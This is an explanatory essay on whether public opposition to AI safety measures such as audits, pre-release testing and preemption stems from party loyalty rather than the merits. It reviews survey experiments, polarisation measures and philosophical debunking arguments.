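# Identity-driven opposition to safety policies, and its bearing on AI

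## What is at issue: party identity and AI safety measures

Identity-driven opposition to a safety policy comes from a person's attachment to one group, or dislike of another, rather than from a judgement of the policy. For example, two American voters might both oppose a law requiring AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The first expects the law to entrench large firms because small ones cannot afford the tests. The second knows almost nothing about testing and opposes the law because people he dislikes support it. Only the second voter's opposition is identity-driven, but a poll asking whether they support the law would record the same answer for both.

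The first voter's worry about regulatory capture, where an industry bends its regulator to its own ends, is a familiar one. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) mentions it among the considerations that a choice of policy tool can bring into a debate. She could also point to the firms' own conduct. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Anthropic, a rival developer, has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A critic could answer that Anthropic's proposed rules would bind only companies that make very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1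 billion a year on AI research (Baker Botts, 2026, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*). She might reply that the rules would still apply to any small firm that grew large enough.

Whoever is right, the threshold is relevant only to her reason. The second voter would change his mind if he learned that his own side had. His stance is detached, meaning that it would follow the group's position even if the reasons for or against the policy favoured a different one. Supporters divide in the same way. One woman favours mandatory testing because she thinks it would catch faults that a developer in a hurry would miss, while her neighbour favours it because a president he despises is against it. Most real people presumably have both a reason and a loyalty, and because the two usually favour the same position, it is hard to find out which one determines their view.

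If detached stances were common, whether a measure succeeded would depend on who endorsed it first. Jacobson and her co-authors found that AI policy in the US states between 2019 and 2022 had no established party cues (information about which party or party leader supports or opposes a policy). On such a new subject, an early endorsement could matter a great deal. Republican voters might oppose independent audits if a Democratic leader endorsed them first, but support them if a Republican leader did. The audits would work equally well either way, and evidence of whether they caught dangerous models would change few people's minds.

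### Party identification

Party identification is a person's lasting sense of belonging to a party, as distinct from agreeing with its policies. A Republican who favours strict AI audits is still a Republican if she thinks of herself as one. The concept dates from work by Campbell and colleagues in 1960. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* (Druckman, Green and Iyengar, 2023) describes two parts of it, a belief about oneself and a feeling. Identifiers sense a common purpose with fellow partisans and compare the rival party unfavourably with their own. The attachment often shifts in young adulthood and becomes more stable with age. Many Americans are only weakly attached to a party, but those who do identify with one change slowly, if at all.

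Surveys measure party identity by asking people how they see themselves. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey project, has used nearly the same question since 1952. Interviewers ask people whether they "usually think of" themselves as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent, "or what". *Clarification of "apolitical" codes in the party identification summary variable* (DeBell, Krosnick and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the wording, which is deliberately about self-image rather than votes or policies. Those who name a party then say whether they identify with it strongly or not very strongly, and everyone else says whether they feel closer to one party. The answers place most people on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat through pure independent to strong Republican. A few don't fit on the scale, including people who told interviewers in 1952 that they "don't mess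 in politics".

Pollsters differ in how they classify independents who lean towards a party. The Pew Research Center counts them with that party (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). YouGov often groups people by the first question alone, which leaves leaners among the independents. "Republicans" can therefore refer to different sets of people in Pew and YouGov reports, and a reader comparing the two firms' party gaps on AI has to check which set each one used.

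Scholars also disagree about where the attachment comes from, and the disagreement affects how one should read any such gap. Druckman and his co-authors set out three accounts:

- People choose the party whose positions lie nearest their own.
- People keep a running tally of how well the parties, and above all their presidents, have performed.
- People like some social groups and dislike others, associate those groups with parties, and feel about the parties accordingly.

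If people chose their party only for its policy positions, a man who opposes AI licensing might have become a Republican because he opposes regulation in general. The match between his party and his opinion would then not be a sign of detachment.

### Issue polarisation, affective polarisation and sorting

Issue polarisation is a wide gap between parties' positions on a policy. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters. Either can exist without the other. Two parties could disagree sharply about who should pay when an AI system causes harm and remain on good terms, or they could agree on a bill and still dislike each other.

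The usual measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Druckman and colleagues report that the average gap among Americans has grown since the 1970s, mainly because ratings of the other party have fallen, so some researchers look only at the rating of the other party, called the out-party. The measure is imprecise, because a respondent who gives "the Democratic Party" a low number may be thinking of senators or of neighbours who vote Democratic. The review *Measuring affective polarization* (2026) concludes that after nearly 15 years of research there is still considerable uncertainty about how best to measure it.

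Hostility of this kind drives the second voter, but it does not have to affect a person's views on policy. Someone can despise Democrats, for example, and still want the same audits they want.

Sorting is the process by which people's party and opinions come into line. It can open a gap between the parties without changing the balance of opinion in the country. Suppose there are 100 voters, 50 in each party, and 60 of them favour AI audits. At first, 30 supporters are in each party, so the party gap is zero. Some years later, 45 of the 50 Democrats and 15 of the 50 Republicans favour audits. The total is still 60, but the parties are now 60 percentage points apart. Voters could have moved to the party that shared their view of audits, or kept their party and changed their view to fit. Only voters who changed their view to fit their party could have that view detached from party loyalty, and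 even some of them may have been persuaded by a good argument from their own side.

Americans have sorted into parties by race, religion and region as well as by opinion, so party is now tied to much else in a person's life. Mason (2015), in *I Disrespectfully Agree*, treated the effects of sorting on social polarisation and on issue polarisation as separate questions. As the title suggests, people can share opinions and still dislike each other. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that partisans have sorted across whole policy domains rather than issue by issue. If so, a voter who sees AI testing as "regulation of business" may divide from the other party on it as she does on other regulation. Her reason could be party loyalty or a long-held principle about government.

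### What a survey experiment can show

Suppose a poll finds that Republicans favour an AI testing law less than Democrats do. Party loyalty might have shaped their opinions, their opinions might have led them to their party, or a third factor, such as a general distrust of federal agencies, might have influenced both. The poll alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, however many people it surveys.

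A survey experiment can isolate the effect of a party cue. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to two groups. The control group reads a plain description of a law, and the other group reads the same description plus a party cue, such as a statement that Democratic leaders support the law. Because assignment is random, the groups are similar on average in age, party, knowledge of AI and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the cue.

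Researchers state the effect in percentage points. To take invented figures, if 60 per cent of the control group and 52 per cent of the other group favour the law, then the effect of the cue is

52 − 60 = −8 percentage points.

This 8-point fall in support is a relative fall of about 13 per cent, so the unit matters. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 4 points, so a difference of 8 is unlikely to be due to chance. But claims about identity need separate results for each party. If only 400 people in each group are Republicans, the margin for them is about 7 points, and a study of that size could easily miss a real but modest effect.

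Random assignment differs from random sampling, though people often confuse them. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, as Anderson and Bishop describe, which gives nearly every US adult a chance of selection. This lets a pollster generalise from the panel to the country, but it does not show what caused anyone's opinion.

Experiments also have limits. Respondents may have answered differently because they dislike Democrats or because they took Democratic support as a clue to what the law contains, and either could produce the figure of −8. That figure is also an average, so it does not identify which individuals the cue influenced. Finally, a single sentence on a screen is a poor approximation of a year of campaigning.

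### The measures

An AI safety measure is a rule meant to reduce harm from advanced AI. Most federal measures in late 2026 were voluntary. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call, described an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models (the most capable models of their time). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also describes the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September as voluntary. Survey questions therefore mostly concern proposals. Many of the proposals discussed below appear in bills covered by WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) or in the Anthropic draft.

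- Pre-release testing obliges a developer to check a model for serious risks before it releases the model.
- Independent audits bring in outside organisations to examine a developer's practices and models.
- Transparency rules make developers publish safety plans and reports on new models.
- Incident reporting requires them to notify the government when something goes seriously wrong.
- Whistleblower protection shields employees who disclose dangers.
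- Licensing forbids a developer to train or release certain models without government permission.
- Emergency powers let an official or a judge suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.
- A "kill switch" rule obliges developers to keep a working means of shutting their systems down.
- Standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, set out how organisations should identify and monitor them.
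- Liability makes a developer legally answerable for harm that its models cause.
- A limit on pace, such as a pause, halts the development of models above a certain size until safeguards exist.
- A ban on superintelligence permanently prohibits systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities.

AI safety measures differ greatly in what they demand, and a person can consistently want incident reports and reject a ban. For this reason, Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, objects to headlines that conflate a temporary pause, a new federal department and a permanent prohibition. He also points out that local votes against data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Such votes are not evidence of a stance on AI safety measures. A survey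 question about "AI regulation" in general has a related problem, because people may answer it based on their view of government.

### Preemption

Preemption is a federal law or order that stops US states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. It rests on the constitutional clause that makes federal law supreme over state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, in which a federal law explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, in which a court infers that it does. A court can infer this either because federal rules already cover the whole field, as with nuclear safety, or because a state law conflicts with the federal one. Congress can limit preemption with savings clauses, which list the kinds of state law that remain in force.

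An executive order is a weaker tool. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) that a president has no power to eliminate those laws himself.

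Much depends on whether the federal rule is a ceiling, which bars states from going further than Congress, or a floor, which lets them go further and overrides only weaker state laws. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed turning that clause into a floor. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

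Both sides of the preemption debate have ordinary reasons for their positions. Supporters want one set of rules written by people with national expertise, while opponents value experimentation and the closer accountability of state governments. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that inconsistent state laws weigh most on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, responded to the idea of a three-year preemption by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

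Someone who wants strict safety rules could support preemption if the federal standard were strict and oppose it if the standard were weak or missing, so a position on preemption is not in itself a position on safety. Bills nonetheless combine the two. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included mandatory audits and removed some state powers, so one voter might reject it because she thinks audits are a burden, and another because he wants his state to be able to require more. A survey question about the whole bill would count both as opponents, even if party loyalty had not influenced either of them.

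## When a stance has come apart from the merits

Whether a stance is detached depends on what a person would do in circumstances that may never arise. Applying the definition therefore takes a thought experiment in which different groups back the measure, but its text and the evidence about it stay the same. For example, a Republican voter might oppose a law, proposed by Democratic leaders, to protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. If he would favour the same law under Republican sponsors, his stance is detached. If he would oppose it either way, his opposition has some other source.

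A stance can be more or less detached from the merits. To judge how detached it is, compare how far a person's support moves when the backers change and the evidence stays the same with how far it moves when strong new evidence arrives and the backers stay the same. Suppose a woman's support for independent audits, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 70 when her party backs them and 30 when the rival party does. News that auditors have found serious faults at several firms raises her support by only 5 points. Her stance is largely detached, since a change of backers moves it 40 points. Her brother's support moves 5 points with the backers and 40 with the evidence, so he judges audits mostly on the merits. Some people respond to both. *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* (Ferrari, 2026) reports that earlier research by John Bullock found that party cues influenced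 people who had plenty of information about a policy, but that they also used the information.

A Republican who has not read a transparency bill may picture a large new agency when she hears that Democrats support it, and a modest reporting form when she hears that Republicans do. She could reasonably oppose the agency and support the form. The thought experiment therefore has to hold constant what she believes the bill contains, as well as what it really contains, and her beliefs are hard to hold constant.

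### Four things that resemble detachment

People with different values can disagree about a measure while agreeing on every fact about it. A woman who thinks nobody should need the state's permission to write software will oppose AI licensing whoever proposes it, and a man who cares more about preventing rare disasters may accept it. Both are responding to the merits as they see them. But parties can influence people's values. *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, by the philosopher Woodard, describes research by Paul Goren and colleagues in which Republicans learned that Democrats support equality of opportunity. The Republicans' support for that value fell by more than Democrats' support rose. A voter might likewise oppose AI licensing on a principle he absorbed from his party years ago. Switching the sponsors of one bill would not reveal this, because he now holds the principle firmly.

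Self-interested opposition is easier to recognise than identity-driven opposition. An engineer whose savings are in shares of the AI developer she works for may oppose a bill that would make developers liable for the harm their models cause. Her opposition would probably fade if the bill exempted her employer, but not if the bill got a new sponsor. The effect on her shares is a poor guide to whether liability would make AI safer, but she is responding to what the bill would do.

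Deference to a trusted source is harder to distinguish from detachment, because a person who defers changes her mind when her source does. A nurse who has no time to read the FRONTIER Act might adopt the view of a senator whose judgement on technology has impressed her before. If the senator had opposed the bill, the nurse would have opposed it too. Ferrari cites Arthur Lupia's 1994 work on voting shortcuts among the evidence that endorsements can help poorly informed voters decide about as well as they would with more information.

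Woodard sets out the case for relying on one's own party. Citizens in a democracy are expected to have opinions but cannot investigate every issue, so they have to rely on someone. The philosopher Neil Levy, whom she discusses, argues that people look for competence and benevolence in a source, and take a shared political outlook as a sign of benevolence towards them. On this view, a Republican who discounts a Democratic senator's warning about AI may be reasoning sensibly from the little he knows. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) similarly argues that people may give more credence to fellow partisans simply because they infer that fellow partisans are more likely to be right.

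Woodard agrees that such deference could often be reasonable if members of a party had arrived at the same values independently, but she doubts that most have. According to the research she reviews, people tend to adopt a party early in life from parents and friends, and many of their political values follow from it. Voters who take both their values and their policy views from the party cannot use the values to check the views.

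The nurse would drop the senator's view if she learned that he had not read the bill, or that a developer's lobbyist had written his speech, whereas a detached voter would keep his party's position after hearing the same news.

Solution aversion is doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of it. In an experiment on climate change, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated either a form of regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market response, such as new green technology. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 per cent of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted,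 compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the free market. Democrats' belief did not differ between the two versions.

The effect also appeared on the left. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The gap of 33 percentage points among Republicans is large, but each experiment had fewer than 200 participants. If 40 Republicans read each version, the margin of error on the gap would be about 20 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. A later study co-authored by Graham Dixon of Ohio State University, and discussed in an interview by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, also found that conservatives became more accepting of climate change when messages highlighted free-market solutions. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*,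 an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a failed 2026 attempt to replicate a related finding, that presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values narrows the divide between liberals and conservatives. That attempt varied the moral appeal, not the remedy, so it isn't direct evidence against Campbell and Kay's result, but it is a reason to repeat their experiment with more participants.

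An investor who detests regulation might begin to doubt that AI could assist a biological attack after hearing that licensing is the answer. He might take the danger more seriously if the proposed answer were private insurance. A supporter of a pause who hears that a rival country's progress is a reason to build faster might likewise decide that the rival must be far behind. Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is "about ideology not about party membership", and a different sponsor would not reassure either of these people. Their stances are not detached from the merits, even though dislike of the remedy has distorted their view of the danger.

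### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Applied to an AI safety measure, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Party cues cause people's stances on the measure.
2. Party cues do not track the measure's merits.
3. So people's stances are no evidence about whether the measure is good.

The causal premise is true of some people and false of others, such as those who already agreed with a cue when they heard it. The average effects measured in experiments don't show who belongs to which group. The premise also requires that a cue existed when people formed their views. State AI policy had no established cues in the years that Jacobson and her co-authors studied, so a voter's opinion probably did not come from a party's position on AI, though it might still have come from the party's general attitude to regulation.

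Whether cues track merit depends on how party leaders choose their positions. To take invented figures, suppose a party endorses 80 per cent of the bills that would serve a voter's values and 40 per cent of the bills that would not. If she starts with no idea which kind of bill she is looking at, and so gives each an even chance, an endorsement should raise her confidence that the bill serves her values to

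80 / (80 + 40) ≈ 67 per cent.

Suppose a voter thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad. If her party endorses 60 per cent of good policies and 60 per cent of bad ones, its endorsement should leave her confidence at 50 per cent. Endorsements are more likely to be informative when party leaders question engineers before taking a position. Leaders who oppose an audit bill only because the other party wrote it give their voters no information about whether audits are a good idea.

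An informative cue can also cover only part of the question. A party may know whether audits fit its voters' principles but be a poor judge of whether auditors would catch a dangerous model. Ferrari adds that even in the best case, relying heavily on cues leaves partisans vulnerable, because they have to trust that the party's positions match their interests.

Where both premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it only concerns how much people's opinions count as evidence. Audits might work well even if all their supporters had copied a party leader. Someone who concludes that audits are useless because of where the support came from commits the genetic fallacy of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is false.

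How someone came to hold a belief can still be a good reason for them to be less sure of it. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020), gives the example of an experiment in which people read statistics about pet therapy and form an opinion. The researchers then tell them that most participants who received a subtle prompt came to believe in the therapy, and most of the others did not. A believer who does not know whether he received the prompt should become less confident, even if the statistics support the therapy. Philosophers call this kind of information higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well a person has judged the evidence.

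The same point applies to polls. A million people's support for an audit bill reflects a million judgements, however rough, if each of them examined the bill, but only one if they all followed the same senator.

### Joshi's argument from clustering

Joshi also offers a debunking argument that does not require tracing a particular opinion to a party cue. It starts from nine American political issues, including abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage. He calls them orthogonal, because a position on one does not commit a person to any position on another. Yet people's opinions on them go together. In a survey of 406 people recruited online, political identification correlated with each of the nine answers at between 0.48 and 0.58, ignoring the sign. Support for a higher minimum wage correlated at 0.44 with the belief that police unfairly target African Americans. For comparison,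 Joshi puts the correlation between the height and weight of male college students at around 0.4.

If one side is right about all nine issues, the other must be wrong about all nine. Ignorance doesn't explain such a record, because someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions gets about half of them right. In a hard physics quiz, physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would scatter. Two opposed clusters would require one side to be what Joshi calls anti-reliable, or consistently worse than guesswork. A single error can have that effect within one subject, as when an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity miscalculates every landing. But it is hard to see what single error would mislead people about abortion, wages and guns alike. Joshi thinks it more plausible that neither side is right about everything, and that partisans hold their views for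 reasons that have little to do with the truth. People who agree with one side on everything should therefore become less confident, or adopt some of the other side's views after reading its best arguments.

A defender of one side could answer that a deeper principle connects the issues. Concern for the worst off, for example, might explain left-wing views on both the minimum wage and affirmative action. Joshi replies that the connection depends on disputed facts, such as whether a higher minimum wage puts poor people out of work, so someone with the same concern could reach the opposite conclusions.

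Joshi takes an answer from moral psychology more seriously. Jonathan Haidt's research suggests that conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives could therefore be wrong on many separate issues if these concerns distort moral judgement, or liberals could be if the concerns are a source of moral insight. Joshi accepts that this might vindicate one side, but suspects that Haidt's questionnaire is partly circular. For example, one question is whether chastity is an important virtue, which social conservatives already believe.

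Another philosopher, Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, denies that clustering is suspicious in itself. In his model, some people think independently and have a better-than-even chance of answering each political question correctly, say 0.6. Others copy all the answers of a randomly chosen leader. With ten unrelated questions, an independent thinker gets everything right with a probability of only

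0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006.

Even so, the fully correct set of answers is more common among independent thinkers than any other single set, so their answers cluster around it. The other cluster consists of people who copied a leader. They need not be unusually prone to error, because their leader also gets about 60 per cent of the questions right. Someone who learns that she is in the core of one of two such clusters should raise the probability she gives to being right on every question from 0.006 to about 0.5.

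Hedden's model shows that a cluster can form around the truth, but it gives members of a large party little reason to think that theirs is that cluster. Fewer than 1 in 100 independent thinkers would hold the fully correct set of answers. That set is only one and a half times as common as a set with one particular mistake, which has a probability of 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or about 0.004. On these figures, a bloc the size of an American party would have to consist mostly of followers. Hedden allows that the cluster around the truth may be small and obscure, and may not be either of the main parties.

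He also concedes that if two clusters disagree on a question, and a member has no other evidence about which is right, her confidence in her answer should fall to about 0.5. Hedden and Joshi would therefore give much the same advice to a voter whose only evidence about an AI testing law was her own side's position. She would need evidence about testing itself to be more confident than 0.5.

Both versions of the argument apply to supporters of AI safety measures as well as opponents. A Democrat who favours audits because a Republican president is against them is as open to debunking as a Republican who opposes audits because Democrats like them. If cues that don't depend on the merits produced both stances, neither stance is evidence about whether audits are good policy. A critic who wants to discredit only one side needs a further fact about it, for example that its leaders took a position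 without consulting anyone who understood audits. Without such a fact, only the dispute about the policy itself remains.

### Five tests for detachment

Researchers can approximate swapping the parties' positions with a survey experiment that randomly varies which party respondents are told has endorsed the same text. Ferrari describes a study in which Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that President Trump supported a higher minimum wage and others that he opposed it. Republicans tended to follow him in either direction. This shows that hearing Trump's position changed answers, but not whether people followed him out of loyalty or used his position as a guide to the policy.

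Ferrari tried to separate these explanations. If people use a cue as an informational shortcut, a warning that the cue is unreliable should weaken its effect. The warning reduced the influence of a Republican endorsement by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and by 6 points among Democrats, though the Democratic result was only marginally significant. It had no significant effect when the cue reversed the parties' positions, so the experiment did not settle which explanation is right.

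People sometimes give survey answers they know or suspect are false in order to show loyalty, which is called expressive responding. To test for it, researchers can pay people for correct answers to factual questions, such as whether the July version of the FRONTIER Act required outside audits. If the gap between the parties then shrinks, part of it was probably expressive. Any remaining gap could reflect honest mistakes, which might come from loyalty or from the news people watch. The method works only for questions with a correct answer, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether someone's stance on licensing is sincere.

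A researcher can also check whether opinions on AI audits correlate with opinions on abortion or guns. A strong correlation suggests a common cause but does not identify it, since religion, news sources and trust in government could each produce one. The result also depends on who is in the sample. Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, whose work Joshi cites, found that Americans' opinions on race and economics correlate with each other, but less strongly with opinions on religious issues such as abortion. Among highly educated and skilled white Americans, however, all of these opinions tend to correlate. A lack of correlation does not prove careful judgement either. Joshi imagines a man who takes his politics from tea leaves and ends up with a mixture of liberal and conservative views.

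Evidence about timing can show whether leaders or the public moved first, and whether voters changed their opinion or their party when the two conflicted. Woodard reports Matthew Levendusky's finding that when people's party and policy position no longer matched, they changed the position to fit the party in 53 per cent of cases and changed party to fit the position in 28 per cent. If pollsters asked the same question before and after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and Republican support for preemption rose only after it, that would suggest voters had followed him. But leaders also read polls and may adopt a position early because they expect voters to adopt it. A serious AI accident could also change everyone's mind at once, with politicians merely the first to speak. And even voters who did follow a leader might have had good reason to defer.

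Comparing countries helps to show whether opposition to AI testing comes from a general principle or a local political alliance. If it comes from a belief in small government, people who hold that belief should oppose testing in most democracies. If they oppose it only where their own party's leaders do, the leaders are more likely to be the cause. Such comparisons are especially useful because, as Woodard notes, most of the research she relies on concerns the United States and may not apply elsewhere. But countries also differ in other ways. Conservatives in a country with few AI developers, for example, might accept a testing law simply because it would cost their country little.

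## Following one's own party: what the experiments show

Long before AI became a political subject, researchers ran experiments that swapped the policy positions attributed to each party. In one of the best-known, *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who had firm party ties and cared about welfare. He told them he was studying memory for current events, then had each student read a realistic newspaper report about a state welfare proposal he had invented.

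Some students read about a generous policy that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years and included full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. Others read about a stringent policy that paid $250 a month and cut families off for life after a year and a half. Both were at or beyond the extremes of real American programmes at the time.

The report also gave the parties' positions. In one version, 95 per cent of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the policy, along with 10 per cent of Republicans. In the other, the figures were the other way round. Quotations from politicians on each side accompanied the numbers. The students rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), with these average results:

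| Policy and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Across the two policies, liberals' ratings averaged 5.46 when Democrats were in favour and 3.15 when Republicans were. Conservatives' ratings averaged 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 with Democratic support. Changing the party that supported a policy therefore moved both groups' ratings by more than a third of the scale. Overall, liberals did not prefer generous benefits, nor did conservatives prefer stringent ones. The highest rating came from conservatives who read about a generous programme that Republicans supported.

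The students had noticed the content, however. Both liberals and conservatives rated a policy higher when it ran against its sponsors' usual leanings. When Republicans backed the policy, for example, the generous version received an average rating of 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. One explanation Cohen offers is that people trust politicians more when they take an unexpected position.

To test whether students had a real preference about welfare to begin with, Cohen showed 54 other liberal students one of the two policies, with or without the parties' positions. Students who weren't told the positions rated the generous policy higher than the stringent one, by 4.75 to 3.31. Those who were told rated a stringent policy backed by Democrats higher than a generous one backed by Republicans, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed the party as closely as those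 who said they knew little.

A third study produced the same reversal among 31 conservatives, who saw both policies side by side. Those who learned the parties' positions said they had read the report as carefully as the others, and they remembered about as many details, so inattention probably doesn't explain the reversal.

Few of the students believed that their party had influenced them. In the first study, they rated the influence of the policy's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" at 3.25. In a later study, Cohen asked liberal students how much party lawmakers influenced them and other people. They rated that influence at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 for the average Republican. People's own reports are evidently a poor measure of whether they follow their party, and an accusation that only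 the other side does so deserves some suspicion.

The size of these effects is uncertain. After exclusions, the first study had about nine students for each combination of ideology, policy and sponsor, too few to rule out a moderate effect of the policy's content. The quoted politicians also gave reasons, so the students may have responded to arguments as well as to party. Cohen therefore ran a follow-up with 29 liberals in which the report gave only the percentages. Their average rating of the generous policy was 5.20 with no party information and 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it. Party still had an effect, but it might be smaller in a larger and more varied sample. Cohen accepts that liberals might have resisted if Democrats had proposed ending all state and federal assistance. His reports also gave both parties' positions, so some students may have been reacting against the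 rival party.

### When a leader leaves the party line

Barber and Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) used real endorsements, whereas Cohen had to invent his. President Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on several issues, so the two political scientists could truthfully tell some people that he supported a policy and others that he opposed it. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, about 1,300 people took part.

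Republicans tended to follow Trump in either direction on the minimum wage. Barber and Pope found that four groups were the most likely to follow him this way: people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and self-described conservatives.

The result for self-described conservatives is the most surprising, because they should have been the hardest to move towards a liberal position if "conservative" described their policy views. Barber and Pope conclude that many of them are party loyalists whose claim to be conservative is suspect, and that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideological principle does.

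But people who know little about politics have the most to learn from an endorsement, and people who approve of a president have reason to trust his judgement. Both groups might follow him without wanting to show loyalty. The study also relied on one unusual leader, so it can't show that Democrats would follow a Democratic president as much, though Cohen's results with liberal students suggest that the tendency isn't limited to Republicans.

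People follow a leader less readily when they care about the issue and the leader is moving away from their side. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* builds on Barber and Pope's design and reports that respondents again moved towards Trump's position. But when Republicans considered an issue personally important, they were less likely to accept a liberal cue from him, and a conservative cue had a stronger effect. A Republican who cares deeply about guns might therefore ignore Trump's support for a new restriction and welcome his opposition to one. Loyalty to Trump alone would not produce this difference, so Republicans' own views must also matter.

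Whether people follow their party also depends on how easily they can tell which side a policy belongs to. A 2019 article on the LSE's blogs describes a survey experiment on sales and income taxes, preschool funding, and unemployment benefits. Respondents found some of these policies much harder than others to classify as liberal or conservative. They tended to follow their party on the ambiguous ones, whichever side it took, but needed less guidance on policies that were easier to place, such as those on unemployment benefits.

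Cohen had likewise expected parties to have less influence where a policy's merits and moral associations are already settled, as with abortion. His results don't fit this expectation well, since welfare payments seem about as easy to classify as unemployment benefits, yet the students in his experiments still followed their party. The near-unanimous party support described in the reports they read may have been a stronger cue than people usually encounter.

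Many AI safety measures are hard to place in this sense. Compulsory incident reporting, for example, regulates business, which might appeal to the left, and lets the government learn of threats to national security, which might appeal to the right. Other things being equal, party cues should influence opinions about incident reporting more than opinions about abortion.

### Loyalty and inference

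A Republican might follow Republican leaders out of loyalty, because supporting what they support is part of being a Republican. His position then doesn't depend on the policy's merits. He might also treat their endorsement as a clue to what a policy contains or whether it would work, in which case he is still judging the policy on its merits.

The two are hard to separate. Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of Republicans support an AI audit bill when they hear nothing about its backers, and 60 per cent support it when they learn that Republican leaders do. The endorsement has raised support by 20 percentage points.

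None of these people has read the bill. Some assume that it is light and requires only a short annual check. The others assume that it is heavy and creates a large new agency. Without the endorsement, a quarter assume that it is light, and 70 per cent of them support it, compared with 30 per cent of those who assume that it is heavy. Total support is

0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40 per cent.

Now suppose the endorsement persuades more people that the bill is light, so that 55 per cent think so. If nothing else changed, support would be

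0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 30 = 52 per cent.

Inference would then account for 12 points of the shift. If loyalty added 8 points to support both among those who think the bill is light and among those who think it is heavy, the total would reach 60 per cent. But the same total could come about in other ways:

| Effect of the endorsement | Share who think the bill is light | Support among them | Support among the rest | Total support |
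|---|---|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 25% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Inference only | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Loyalty only | 25% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Inference and loyalty | 55% | 78% | 38% | 60% |

A simple cue experiment records only the totals, 40 and 60. The results would be the same whether loyalty accounted for all 20 points of the difference, 8 of them or none. Recruiting more people would make the two totals more precise but wouldn't show how much of the difference loyalty explains.

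In Cohen's fourth study, 49 liberal students read about a government job-training programme for poor people, and some also read that Democrats opposed it. Average support was 4.97 without this information and 3.67 with it. The students then wrote editorials that they believed would reach a policy institute. Without party information, 76 per cent wrote in favour of the programme, while 71 per cent of those told that Democrats opposed it wrote against it.

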